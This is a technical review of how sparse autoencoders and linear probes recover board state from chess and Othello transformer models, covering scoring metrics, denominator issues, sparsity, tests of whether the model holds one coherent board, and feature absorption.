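| A and B | A, B | "A and B" | A, B |
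| A without B | A | "A without B" | A |
| B without A | B | none | none |
| Neither | none | none | none |

Coverage uses the best single latent for each fact. Either latent detects A with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67. The best latent for B is "A and B", which has the same precision and recall, so coverage is 0.67.

For reconstruction, "A and B" has both facts as labels and "A without B" has the label A. Across the four cases there are four true facts to find. The latents recover three and never make a false prediction, so precision is 1, recall is 0.75, and

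$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.75}{1 + 0.75} = 0.86$$

This is the pooled F1 score. If F1 is instead computed for each case separately, it is 1 for the first two and 0 for the third, which averages to 0.67, excluding the case with nothing to find. The choice between pooling and averaging should matter less in Othello, where every board holds many discs.

If we add a third latent for "B without A", the dictionary recovers both facts in every case, and reconstruction rises to 1. Coverage stays at 0.67 because the new latent is also active in only half the cases of B. A dictionary whose only latent is always on would also have a coverage of 0.67, by the formula for useless latents. Its reconstruction score would be 0, because a precision of 0.5 is too low for the latent to be assigned any labels.

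Dictionaries like the one with three latents are plausible because the sparsity penalty favours combinations, as Bloom pointed out. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an SAE that learns a latent for "red triangle" instead of separate latents for "red" and "triangle". Such an SAE gets lower coverage even when no information is missing. The lower score is appropriate if a researcher wants to read or edit one fact at a time, which requires a latent for each fact, but not if they only want to know whether the information survives.

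### The scores for chess and Othello

The table gives Karvonen and colleagues' best results for the positions of pieces and discs, all from activations after the sixth layer.

| Score | SAE, random-weight model | SAE, trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

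Each SAE score is the best from a large sweep, so the coverage and reconstruction scores for one game may come from different SAEs. A researcher who trains one SAE with default settings should expect lower scores.

Reconstruction scores are far higher than coverage scores in both games. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the gap to latents that detect configurations, such as a white pawn on e4 and a white knight on f3. Each of these latents gets several labels but is a poor detector of any one piece, as in the two-fact example.

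The chess figures in the table are uncertain because an appendix to the same paper gives lower best SAE scores for the same class of properties, 0.67 for reconstruction and 0.41 for coverage. The probe score is 0.98 in both places. With the appendix figures, the reconstruction gap between SAEs and probes would be more than twice as large.

The random-weight control shows that the scores depend on what the game model has learned, but it doesn't measure what the SAE adds to the trained model's own units. After submitting the paper, Karvonen therefore applied both scores to the neurons in the sixth layer's MLP, without an SAE. The Othello neurons did surprisingly well on coverage. Neurons also did well on reconstruction, though SAEs did better. Single neurons thus seem to represent some of the board, and a researcher could find that part without training an SAE. A fair estimate of what SAEs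 contribute would subtract it.

The choice of what to leave out of the list matters as much as the baseline. Chess pieces often stay on their starting squares for many moves, so a detector could guess much of an early position from how far the game had gone. Karvonen and colleagues therefore ignore pieces on their starting squares. They tested the effect on an SAE trained on the first layer of the chess model, where probes find very little of the board. Its reconstruction score fell from 0.52 to 0.01 when starting squares were excluded. The score of the probe on the sixth layer fell only from 0.99 to 0.98 when the researchers ignored both starting squares and empty squares, so these exclusions remove easy points without making the task much harder for a detector that reads the board.

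They also limited the test to positions where white is about to move. In chess, this means reading the activation at the full stop after a move number. The correct board is unclear partway through a move, for instance at the "f" in "Nf3".

### From squares to strategy

Besides piece positions, Karvonen and colleagues scored chess properties that matter for legal moves and strategy. The table shows some of these properties, and its last column gives the reconstruction score of an SAE on the random-weight model.

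| Property | Probe F1 | SAE reconstruction | SAE coverage | Random-weight reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| En passant capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Player to move still has a queen | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Player to move may still castle | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Player to move could give check | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.03 |
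| A piece is pinned | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Player to move has a fork | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.00 |

En passant is a capture that a pawn can make only on the move right after an enemy pawn advances two squares and lands beside it. The SAE recovers en passant almost as well as the probe does, even though it is rare. For pins, the SAE's reconstruction score is only 0.20.

The difference between 0.92 and 0.20 is not a reliable measure of how well SAEs work, because the probe for pins reaches only 0.67 even with labels. The model may not represent pins along a single direction, or at all. The clearest failure in the table is "could give check". The probe detects it with an F1 of 0.93, so the information is linearly decodable, yet the SAE's reconstruction score is 0.27. Karvonen and colleagues explain that few latents reach 95% precision for this property.

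Some high scores are weaker evidence of board recovery than they seem. For "still has a queen", an SAE on an untrained model scores 0.95, and the trained model's SAE scores only 0.02 higher. Players tend to lose their queens as the game goes on, so the length of the transcript is nearly enough to guess the answer.

The perfect score for check has a different problem, which the random-weight control doesn't reveal. Chess notation marks a check with a plus sign after the move. *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check* reports that when the sign is removed from the transcript but the moves are unchanged, almost none of the latents that are good at detecting check become active. The model then has almost a 40% chance of predicting an illegal move that leaves the king in check. Raising the latents' activations makes a king move much more likely, so the SAE has found something the model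 uses, but "the last move was marked as check" describes it better than "in check". A score based on labels can't separate the two descriptions when they agree in nearly all the games.

### A ceiling of two thirds

The Othello coverage of 0.52 may be too low for a reason that has nothing to do with SAEs. Cao and colleagues noticed that the software lists three properties for each square, "mine", "blank" and "theirs", which makes 192. It ignores the blank ones, and this leaves 128 properties that can score above zero. But it still divides the total by 192. Even a perfect dictionary would then have a coverage of only

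$$\frac{128}{192} = 0.667$$

On this account, the 0.52 should be multiplied by 192/128, which gives an average F1 of 0.78 over the properties that count. A latent with perfect precision reaches an F1 of 0.78 when it fires on 64% of the true cases. A score of 0.78 is much closer than 0.52 to what we would see with one latent per fact.

The published paper doesn't match this description. Karvonen and colleagues define the Othello set as 128 properties and divide by the size of the set, so by their definition there is no ceiling and 0.52 can be taken at face value. Only Cao and colleagues report that the software divides by 192. The probe's score of 0.99 can't have been calculated with that divisor, so if Cao and colleagues are right, the two Othello coverage scores in the results table are on different scales.

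The random-weight model's score gives a rough check on which divisor was used. An Othello board gains one disc per move, from 4 at the start to 64 at the end, so on average a little over half the squares are occupied. Each of the 128 facts is then true in about a quarter of positions, and a latent that is always on would have an F1 of about 0.4 for a typical fact. Dividing by 192 instead of 128 turns a coverage of 0.4 into about 0.27, which is what Karvonen and colleagues report for the random-weight model. If the divisor were 128, their SAE would have done clearly worse than an always-on latent. That is possible, because an SAE need not contain such a latent, and the match with 192 could be a coincidence, but the result favours the account of Cao and colleagues.

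If the ceiling is real, the coverage gap between SAEs and probes in Othello shrinks from 0.47 to about 0.21. The reconstruction score doesn't change, because calculating it doesn't involve dividing by the number of properties.

Chess may have a milder version of the same problem. Pawns can never stand on the first or last rank, so 32 of the 768 properties are impossible. Ignoring the starting squares removes another 32. If the average includes all 768, the highest possible coverage is 704/768, or 0.92, and the reported 0.48 is about 52% of that maximum. Cao and colleagues worked only on Othello and do not discuss this.

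Cao and colleagues left their own coverage figures uncorrected to keep them comparable with the earlier ones. Comparing Othello coverage across papers therefore requires knowing which divisor each paper used.

### Two hundred latents for one board

Both scores also depend on how many latents can be active at once. Cao and colleagues compared eight SAE designs on Othello-GPT, each with 8,192 latents. At default settings, their L0 (the average number of active latents) ranged from 32.5 to 1,808, so comparing them directly would have mixed the effects of design and sparsity. The researchers instead averaged the L0 values of each design's best configuration, which gave about 219, and chose the SAE from each design with the L0 closest to that average. The chosen SAEs had L0 values between 184 and 260.

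Board reconstruction scores ranged from 0.464 to 0.938, about a factor of two, among SAEs with the same number of latents and nearly the same number active.

The range of scores is better evidence of how much designs can vary than of which one is best. Cao and colleagues selected the final SAEs for their sparsity, so a low-scoring design might do much better at another L0. Karvonen and colleagues trained five of the eight SAEs on raw activations, and Cao and colleagues trained the other three on rescaled activations. The sample of games is also slightly unbalanced, which could skew averages over squares. The file Cao and colleagues used was cut off at a size limit, so one of the four possible first moves opens only 10.8% of the games, instead of the 25% expected from symmetry.

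An L0 of 219 is sparse relative to the dictionary, at 2.7% of its features, but it equals 43% of the activation's 512 dimensions. Any 512 independent directions can reconstruct every possible activation exactly if all of them may be active. An SAE that can choose a new set of 219 directions for each position comes fairly close to that freedom, so an accurate reconstruction is weaker evidence of real structure than it would be with an L0 of 20.

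L0 can also be compared with the number of facts needed to describe the board. Exactly one of Huben's three facts is true for each square, so a complete description needs 64 facts, or about 34 in an average position if it lists only the discs. An L0 of 219 is more than three active latents per square. Huben accepted 122 active latents in his own SAE because a perfect dictionary would need 64 for the board and some more for whatever else the model represents.

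Cao and colleagues' selection method also pushed their chosen L0 of 219 upwards. They ranked configurations by coverage, reconstruction, loss recovered and variance explained, weighted equally, and left sparsity out of the ranking. Loss recovered and variance explained usually improve as L0 rises, so the figure doesn't show that an SAE needs about 200 active latents to capture an Othello board.

More active latents also give the reconstruction rule more labels to use, which could inflate the score. But Karvonen and colleagues found that both their scores were highest near the bend in the curve of loss recovered against L0, where further active latents begin to add little. L0 also overstates how many latents the scores use, since it counts every activation above zero, while the best threshold was often 10% or 20% of the maximum. Still, a reconstruction score of 0.95 with 64 active latents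 would be a much stronger result than the same score with 219, and a researcher examining the latents by hand would have less than a third as many to read at each move.

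## Whether the model holds one complete board

Every board score depends on the assumption that the network contains a board for an SAE to recover. The evidence for this comes mostly from probes that read one square at a time. Accurate readings of all 64 squares could come from a single representation that the network uses for every prediction, or from many partial records that separate rules maintain and that usually agree.

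Near-perfect probes still leave room for incomplete boards. If a probe reads each square with 99.4% accuracy and its errors are independent, it gets all 64 squares right in only

$$0.994^{64} \approx 0.68$$

of positions. Errors probably cluster in difficult positions, which would raise this share. But one wrong square can matter a great deal. Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, point out that a chess position with one king missing is still more than 98% accurate by squares, although it makes no sense as a position.

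Edits are better evidence for a shared board. Flipping one disc can make some moves legal and others illegal, and in the experiments of Nanda and colleagues, the model's predictions nearly always changed to match. If each prediction relied on a separate record of that disc, a single edit would be unlikely to change them all. However, the researchers added the edit at every layer, so this result doesn't show where the model reads the board.

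### Looking for a second copy

When Singh and colleagues deleted the directions their probe used and trained a new one, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%. The original probe computes one score each for "mine", "theirs" and "empty", using the weight vectors $w_m$, $w_t$ and $w_e$. Adding the same number to all three scores doesn't change the probabilities, so the probe depends on only two directions:

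$$\Delta_1 = w_m - w_e, \qquad \Delta_2 = w_t - w_e$$

The researchers removed everything the activation contains along these directions,

$$x' = x - QQ^{\top}x$$

where the columns of $Q$ are two perpendicular unit vectors spanning the same plane as $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$. They trained the new probe on $x'$.

The 33% is what random guessing among three answers would give, but it is oddly low for a trained probe because the three answers aren't equally common. Nanda and colleagues report that always naming the most likely state of each square at each move is right 61.8% of the time, without looking at the activations. A probe that had learned only these frequencies should score about as well. However, their own probes on an untrained network scored just 34 to 37%, so the low figures may come from how researchers train or score this kind of probe. In that case, 33% does suggest that no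 linear copy was left. If the new probe failed to train, the result is much weaker evidence of that.

Even on the favourable reading, the result covers only one layer and linear probes. A nonlinear copy of the board could survive the deletion, and later layers might rebuild the board from activations at earlier moves. One could check this by deleting the directions and testing whether the model still predicts legal moves. If it did, it would have another way to work them out.

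### Many local rules

Some researchers think that Othello-GPT works out the board with a "bag of heuristics", meaning many separate rules that each cover a small region, rather than one general procedure. Singh and colleagues describe an example from the 2024 work behind this view. An early-layer neuron detects that a player has just moved to A4 and that B4 and C4 are occupied. It then pushes the representations of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

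The rule is right when the move trapped discs in that row, but it doesn't check whose discs were there. If B4 already belonged to the player who moved, the move trapped nothing in that direction, and C4 may still belong to the opponent. Other parts of the network then have to correct the mistake.

The architecture makes rules of this kind likely. Nanda and colleagues note that a transformer would need about 60 layers to compute the board by starting from the four initial discs and applying a full game's moves one after another. Othello-GPT has eight layers, so it must work on many parts of the board at once. It could still hold a single board, because many rules can write their results to the same directions, and the probes and edits suggest that they do.

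The network also seems to process the board in small pieces. Singh and colleagues fitted a small decision tree to each neuron to predict its activation from the contents of the squares, the last move and the discs that move flipped. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Typical rules concern a few squares in a line, such as an empty square followed by one of "their" discs and one of "mine", which makes the empty square a legal move.

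To test these rules, the researchers chose two such patterns for each square, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They switched off the neurons that respond to one pattern and compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with those where the other did. Outside the central 16 squares, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with the switched-off pattern and 0.76% of positions with the other. This suggests that the neurons do roughly what their rules describe. But in most cases the model still gave the move a fair probability, so other mechanisms must contribute.

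None of these neurons depends on a complete board, and late in the game the model's predictions may not either. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which their probes read all 64 squares correctly with the first at which the model's top predictions were exactly the legal moves. From about move 30, the predictions were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common as the game went on. As the board fills up, a larger share of the empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough to predict them. Edits to the board representation still changed the predictions as expected in the endgame, so the model still used it.

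### The same board by different moves

A model's predictions can also show whether it has one board. If the model uses the history of the game only to work out the board, two move orders that reach the same position should lead to the same predictions. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a set of tests.

"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" shows why legal next moves are weak evidence. Its example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each, played until every column is full. A model that picks a column at random represents nothing about the board, yet its move is legal in more than 99% of states. Telling two boards apart may require looking many moves ahead.

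Their compression test does this for pairs of games that reach the same board:

1. Simulate 1,000 random games and choose a board that at least two of them reached.
2. Give the model the moves of one game and sample 30 continuations to the end, using only moves with a probability above 1%.
3. Give it the moves of the other game and check whether every move in those continuations still has a probability above 1%.
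4. Count the pair as a failure if even one move falls below the threshold.

The distinction test uses two different boards. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be move lists that lead to them, and let $B$ be the set of shortest continuations that are legal after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$. If $L(s)$ is the set of continuations the model accepts after $s$, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap (L(s_1) \setminus L(s_2))|}{|B|}$$

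is the share of real differences that the model reproduces. Precision is the share of the differences in the model's behaviour that are real. In practice the researchers estimate both from samples.

They also ran a detour test, letting the model play but sometimes replacing its move with a random legal one. The last two columns show the share of games in which all the model's moves were legal.

| Model | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | 1% detours | 10% detours |
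|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 | – | – |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

This is strong evidence that the predictions of the model trained on synthetic games depend on the board and hardly at all on the moves that led to it. Nanda, Singh, Cao and their colleagues studied this model. The championship model looks much worse, although Vafa and colleagues say the two seem similar when judged by legal-move rates and probes.

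The compression score of zero may exaggerate how bad the championship model is. Its test boards come from random games, and tournament players would rarely reach them. The 1% threshold also suits the synthetic model better. If ten moves are legal, that model should give each about 10% and the rest almost nothing. A model of human play gives many legal moves a probability near 1%, so small differences between two histories can move a probability across the threshold. With 30 long continuations, this is very likely to happen at least once. The two histories may also give different evidence about who is playing, so a perfect predictor of human moves could fail the test while representing the same board both times.

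The detour scores don't have this problem, but they also need careful interpretation. The championship model's illegal-move rate is 5.17%. If errors were independent, only about 4% of 60-move games would be free of them, which is close to the model's score with 10% detours. Surprisingly, all its games were legal without detours. Presumably it stays in familiar lines of play when it chooses every move itself, and a detour takes it out of them.

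A probe can succeed on a model that fails the compression test. Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on random routes through Manhattan, given as lists of turns. A linear probe identified the current intersection with 99% accuracy, and nearly every turn the model predicted was possible. Yet the model failed the compression test for half the states, accepting different continuations after two routes to the same place. It passed every time when the test looked only one turn ahead. So an activation can contain the correct state while the model's later predictions still depend on the route.

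Yuan and Søgaard argue that language models do learn the Othello board, but one of their results suggests otherwise. When they had GPT-2 produce two moves instead of one, its error rate rose from under 0.1% to 5.2% on synthetic games, and from 5.6% to 28.1% on championship games. If errors on the two moves were independent, the rates would have risen to only about 0.2% and 11%. But the original model trained on synthetic games plays whole games legally in the detour test, so the increase may be due more to Yuan and Søgaard's models or procedure than to a limit on what such networks can represent.

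*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) uses a stricter standard, under which a model is sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal history that leaves one available. Even an error rate of 0.01% makes the synthetic model unsound. But a sound model may still not hold the whole board, because soundness requires only one legal choice each time.

The championship result is a reason for caution about Chess-GPT's board, since Chess-GPT also learned from human games, although it had more than a hundred times as many. The choice of test games matters too, because common openings and familiar arrangements of pieces can hide errors in how a network updates the board. In *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, Walker and Lyons (2026) used labels to train networks to output the full chess state after every move. Scores on human games had largely levelled off at about 18 million parameters,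 but the architectures still scored differently on random legal games of the same length at about 43 million.

### One network, two boards

So far, each list of moves has determined one board. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks of the same design as Othello-GPT on mixtures of two versions of Othello, where the same list can produce different boards. Each mixture contained 20 million games from each version, and in most mixtures one version was the standard game. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs. Many move lists are legal both in this variant and in standard Othello but produce different boards, so a model trained on both games has to combine the legal moves from each to predict well.

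The network largely used one shared board for both games rather than two separate ones. The probe directions for the two games had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in the early and late layers (1 means the same direction), and directions learned from one game worked nearly as well for editing the other. The directions differed most for squares where the two boards often disagree. A small circuit in the fourth and fifth layers compares the games on those squares and influences which rules the model applies. Steering this circuit could shift the predictions towards either game before any move had revealed which one it was.

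The result was different for a more distant variant, in which trapped discs disappear and players may move next to any of their own discs. Random games of this variant almost never remain legal in standard Othello beyond move 12, so tracking both boards would have done little to improve the model's predictions. On move lists that were legal in both games, probes for the standard board were about 99% accurate, while probes for the variant's board were only 67% accurate, although they worked well on ordinary games of the variant. Steering an early layer towards the variant raised their accuracy from 67% to 77%. It seems that the model's early layers select one game and its representation of the other board then degrades.

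These results come from linear probes and equal mixtures of two games, but they complicate the idea that a model holds one complete board. The same square can have two correct contents, and a network may represent a board well on some inputs and poorly on others. An SAE's score therefore depends on which board researchers check and which games they use.

### What the activation holds besides the board

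Even in ordinary Othello, the activations contain more than the current position. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to detect which discs the last move had flipped, and these reached an F1 score of 0.97. The current position doesn't always determine which discs were flipped, because different last moves can lead to it. The model also uses this information. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for a disc reduced the average number of errors, measured against the board without that flip, from 1.69 to 0.49.

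Cao and colleagues found that linear probes can also detect whether a move was legal and, if not, which rule it broke: playing on an occupied square, trapping nothing or moving out of turn. By the last layer, the activation must also contain the model's prediction of the legal next moves, because the model computes its output from that activation.

In chess, the legal moves depend on more than the contents of the squares. A king that has moved and returned to its starting square can no longer castle, though the board looks the same. Walker and Lyons therefore describe a chess state with 75 labels: 64 for the squares and 11 for whose turn it is, castling rights, en passant and two move counters. These labels leave out the earlier positions needed to detect a draw by repetition. Chess-GPT also represents the players' skill, which isn't part of the game state but helps it predict their moves.

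### Three denominators

Since the board is only part of what the activation holds, one could measure an SAE against what a probe can decode, what the model causally uses, or everything the activation encodes. The first two overlap but differ, as a few properties of Othello-GPT and similar models show:

| Property | Linear probe | Effect of editing it |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of a square, middle layers | About 99% accurate | Predicted moves change to fit |
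| Contents of a square, last two layers | 99.5% accurate | None, in Hazineh and colleagues' model |
| Disc flipped by the last move | F1 up to 0.97 | Predicted moves mostly change to fit |
| Last move broke a rule | Decodable | Cao and colleagues leave this to future work |

Suppose an activation encodes 400 properties. Researchers have labelled 128 of them, and the model uses 160, including some that nobody has labelled. An SAE recovers 200 properties, including 120 of the labelled ones and 130 of those the model uses. It has then recovered 94% of the labelled properties, 81% of those the model uses and 50% of all 400.

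Board scores use the first denominator, which is the easiest to check but depends on the labels and the type of probe. In 2022, linear probes seemed unable to recover the contents of the squares. A year later, with better labels, linear probes could recover them from the same network.

The second denominator is closer to what a researcher needs to explain the model's behaviour, but finding it takes an experiment for each property. Edits can also mislead, because a property may matter only in rare positions or another part of the network may compensate for the change. Chawla and colleagues found that removing their conflict circuit reduced the probability on legal moves only from 0.999 to 0.964, which on its own might suggest that the circuit hardly mattered, but the probability on moves legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold.

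Nobody can list the properties in the third denominator, and it isn't clear how to count them. For example, "my disc is on c4" and "my disc is on d4" are two properties, but having discs on both squares could count as a third, and so on for every combination. Variance explained avoids the counting, but it doesn't show which properties the SAE missed.

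## Whether missing board information is lost or spread over many latents

For the chess fact "the player to move could give check", the linear probe has an F1 of 0.93, while the SAE's board reconstruction score is 0.27. The SAE either discarded the fact or spread it over latents that the scoring rule can't combine. Someone who reads the dictionary one latent at a time would miss the fact in both cases, but a better readout would recover it if it is only spread out.

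### From the board to the reconstruction

The moves of a game determine both the board $B$ and the activation $x$. The SAE computes its latent code $f$, the list of all latent activations, from $x$ alone, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ from $f$ alone:

$$\text{moves} \;\to\; x \;\to\; f \;\to\; \hat{x}$$

Neither step has any other access to the game, so neither can add information about the board. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality:

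$$I(B; x) \;\geq\; I(B; f) \;\geq\; I(B; \hat{x})$$

The mutual information $I(B; x)$ measures how much knowing $x$ reduces uncertainty about the board. If a square's three states are equally likely, knowing its state exactly removes $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58, bits of uncertainty.

The inequality concerns an ideal decoder with unlimited power and precision. If the latents for two boards differ only in the sixth decimal place of one latent, such a decoder can tell the boards apart, so even a poor SAE may keep nearly all the information in this sense. Researchers usually want to know what a simple classifier can read from the latents, and the inequality doesn't apply to that.

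Linear probe accuracy can even rise from $x$ to $f$, because $f$ is a nonlinear function of $x$. The labels "black" and "white", which defeated the first linear probes on Othello-GPT, show how. Let $m$ be 1 if the disc on c4 belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $s$ be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc is black whenever $m$ and $s$ are equal, and a linear probe can't detect this from $m$ and $s$. But an SAE might have these two latents:

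$$f_1 = \text{ReLU}(m + s - 1), \qquad f_2 = \text{ReLU}(-m - s - 1)$$

The first latent is 1 when the disc is the player's own and it is black's turn. The second is 1 when the disc is the opponent's and it is white's turn. Both are otherwise 0. Their sum is 1 exactly when the disc is black, so a linear probe on $f$ reads the colour perfectly. The encoder has done the nonlinear step that the probe can't do, without adding any information.

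The step from $f$ to $\hat{x}$ offers no such gain, because the decoder is linear. For any probe with weights $w$ and offset $c$,

$$w \cdot \hat{x} + c = (W_{\text{dec}}^{\top} w) \cdot f + (w \cdot b_{\text{dec}} + c)$$

Every linear probe on $\hat{x}$ is therefore also a linear probe on $f$, so the best probe on $f$ is at least as good as the best probe on $\hat{x}$. With limited training data, a trained probe on $f$ can still do worse, since it may have to learn 8,192 weights per class instead of 512.

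### Five readouts

Researchers can train a probe on $x$, on all of $f$ or on $\hat{x}$. They can also limit the probe to the $k$ most useful latents, or use a single latent, as coverage does. The drop from one readout to another helps to locate the problem:

| Comparison | What a large drop suggests |
|---|---|
| From $x$ to all of $f$ | The encoder discarded the fact or made it hard to read linearly |
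| From all of $f$ to $\hat{x}$ | Decoder directions overlap, so the reconstruction blurs cases that the latents kept apart |
| From all of $f$ to the best $k$ latents | The fact is spread over more than $k$ latents |
| From the best $k$ latents to one | A few latents share the fact |

A good score on all of $f$ is not much of an achievement by itself. If two latents have opposite encoder weights $u$ and $-u$ and no offsets, then

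$$\text{ReLU}(u \cdot x) - \text{ReLU}(-u \cdot x) = u \cdot x$$

An untrained encoder with 512 such pairs would let a linear probe recover $x$ completely, but half its latents would be active at a time. The score is therefore more informative when L0 is low, and a random encoder with the same L0 would be a useful control.

A probe on $f$ can also combine weak evidence from latents that are too imprecise to count towards board reconstruction. So a probe might still read "could give check" well from $f$, despite the score of 0.27.

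The lower end of the scale also needs a reference point. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) computes one for Othello by measuring how accurately the board can be predicted by assuming that no disc is ever flipped. Accuracy above this floor reflects information about flips, which are the hard part of tracking the game. If a probe scored 99% on $x$ but fell to the floor on $f$, the SAE would have kept the information about where players had moved but lost the information about which discs were later flipped.

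### Why one square seldom gets one latent

Bloom's argument that sparsity favours combinations becomes stronger as the combinations grow. Suppose $n$ facts are true together and the model represents them by orthogonal unit vectors. The sparsity penalty is then $n\lambda$ with separate latents but only $\sqrt{n}\,\lambda$ with one latent for the whole combination. For six squares, the penalties are $6\lambda$ and about $2.45\lambda$. A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, but its training also favours combinations, because using fewer latents for the board leaves more to reconstruct everything else.

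The limit is the size of the dictionary. Six squares with three possible states each have $3^6 = 729$ patterns. Ten groups of six squares and one group of four cover the whole Othello board and need

$$10 \times 729 + 81 = 7{,}371$$

latents, which would fit into a dictionary of 8,192. Such an SAE would describe every board exactly with 11 active latents. But if all patterns were equally common, the best latent for "my disc is on c4" would be active in only 1 of the 243 patterns that include the disc. Its F1 would be about 0.008. Sixteen latents together would catch under 7% of the cases, while a linear probe on all of $f$ could simply add up the 243 latents and read the square perfectly.

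This example shows that a probe on a few latents can fail almost completely on a fact that the code contains in full. Real SAEs are far less extreme, since Karvonen and colleagues report much higher coverage scores. Real patterns also vary widely in frequency, and an SAE gains most by giving latents to the common ones.

### Absorption

A fact may also have its own latent that is inactive in some of the cases where it should be active. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, traced this to hierarchies, in which one feature is present only if a more general one is. For example, the word "short" starts with S, so an SAE can include the direction for "starts with S" in its latent for "short" and leave the "starts with S" latent off when that word appears.

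To see why training favours this, let $g$ be the direction of the general feature and $h$ that of the specific one, at right angles and with length 1. Chanin and colleagues describe the degree of absorption by a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| General | $g - \delta h$ | $g$ |
| Specific | $h$ | $h + \delta g$ |

When both features are present, the input is $g + h$. The general latent then has an activation of $1 - \delta$ and the specific one an activation of 1. The reconstruction is

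$$(1-\delta)\,g + (h + \delta g) = g + h$$

which is exact for every $\delta$. If both features occur together with probability $p_{11}$ and the general one occurs alone with probability $p_{10}$, the expected sum of activations is

$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

This sum falls as $\delta$ rises, so full absorption minimizes it. With $p_{11} = 0.05$ and $p_{10} = 0.20$, full absorption lowers the sum from 0.30 to 0.25, but the general latent then misses a fifth of its true cases.

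The proof lets the specific latent's decoder direction grow to length $\sqrt{2}$ without a penalty. Karvonen and colleagues keep all decoder directions at length 1, so the latent would have to activate more strongly instead. The sum would then be 0.27, and absorption would still be advantageous.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect by training an SAE with four latents on artificial data with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature could occur only with a general one, the general feature's latent switched off whenever the specific feature was present. If the general feature's strength varied, its latent sometimes stayed weakly active, at about a fifth of its usual level. An activation threshold can turn this weak activity into a miss.

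One study looked at how the language model Gemma 2 2B represents a word's first letter. One latent in an SAE from an early layer detected words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. The "short" latent's decoder direction was only about a fifth as closely aligned with the probe for S as the S latent's, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe direction. Deleting its whole contribution made the model much less likely to name the right letter, while deleting only the part outside the probe direction had no significant effect. The reconstruction therefore still contained the information about the letter, and the model used it.

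They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their measure counts only cases where the letter latents are completely off and a single other latent dominates, so it probably understates how common absorption is. Some low scores have other causes. For example, the letter "L" had separate latents for uppercase and lowercase, and a probe on both did clearly better than a probe on either alone. This kind of split is easy to fix, but fixing absorption may require adding a latent for every exceptional word.

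Features in board games also form hierarchies. "My discs are on c4 and d4" implies "my disc is on c4", so a latent for the pair could absorb the feature for c4 alone. Chanin and colleagues measured absorption only in language models, so we don't know how much of the loss in game SAEs it causes. Where it occurs, it should lower the score of a single latent but not the score of a probe on $\hat{x}$.

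### Explaining the latents of a small Othello model

Zhang instead started from latents and looked for descriptions of them. His transformer for 6×6 Othello has six layers and a 128-dimensional residual stream. Linear probes on $x$ classified squares as "mine", "theirs" or "empty" with 79.0% accuracy after the first layer and 98.0% after the fifth. He trained an SAE with 8,192 latents for each layer, and in every SAE except the last layer's, most latents never became active.

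He then fitted a decision tree to each latent that was active often enough to test. Each tree predicts whether its latent is active from the answers to up to ten yes-or-no questions in sequence, chosen from his roughly 700 descriptions of the game. The table numbers the layers from zero, as he does.

| Layer | Latents tested | L0 | Tree F1 above 0.99 | Tree F1 above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 617 | 29.7 | 35.8% | 50% |
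| 1 | 714 | 45.4 | 28.2% | 61% |
| 2 | 663 | 37.4 | 20.7% | 64% |
| 3 | 351 | 24.0 | 15.4% | 64% |
| 4 | 460 | 22.9 | 10.2% | 59% |
| 5 | 4,108 | 256.1 | 6.8% | 43% |

Zhang concludes that latents become harder to interpret with depth. The share of latents that fit a rule near-perfectly clearly falls with depth, but the share that meets the looser standard rises at first and falls sharply only in the last layer. Most middle-layer latents seem to follow a rule approximately, with exceptions that his descriptions don't capture. The simplest latents detect that nobody has yet played on a certain square, which means it is still empty.

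The F1 scores may overstate the rules' accuracy. Zhang fitted the trees to samples with equal numbers of active and inactive cases, although the average latent in layer 4 is active in only about 3% of positions. Suppose a rule correctly identifies 99% of active cases and wrongly flags 1% of inactive ones. Its F1 is 0.99 on a balanced sample but about 0.86 when the latent is active in 3% of positions. If he also balanced the validation samples, some of the near-perfect rules are less reliable than their scores suggest.

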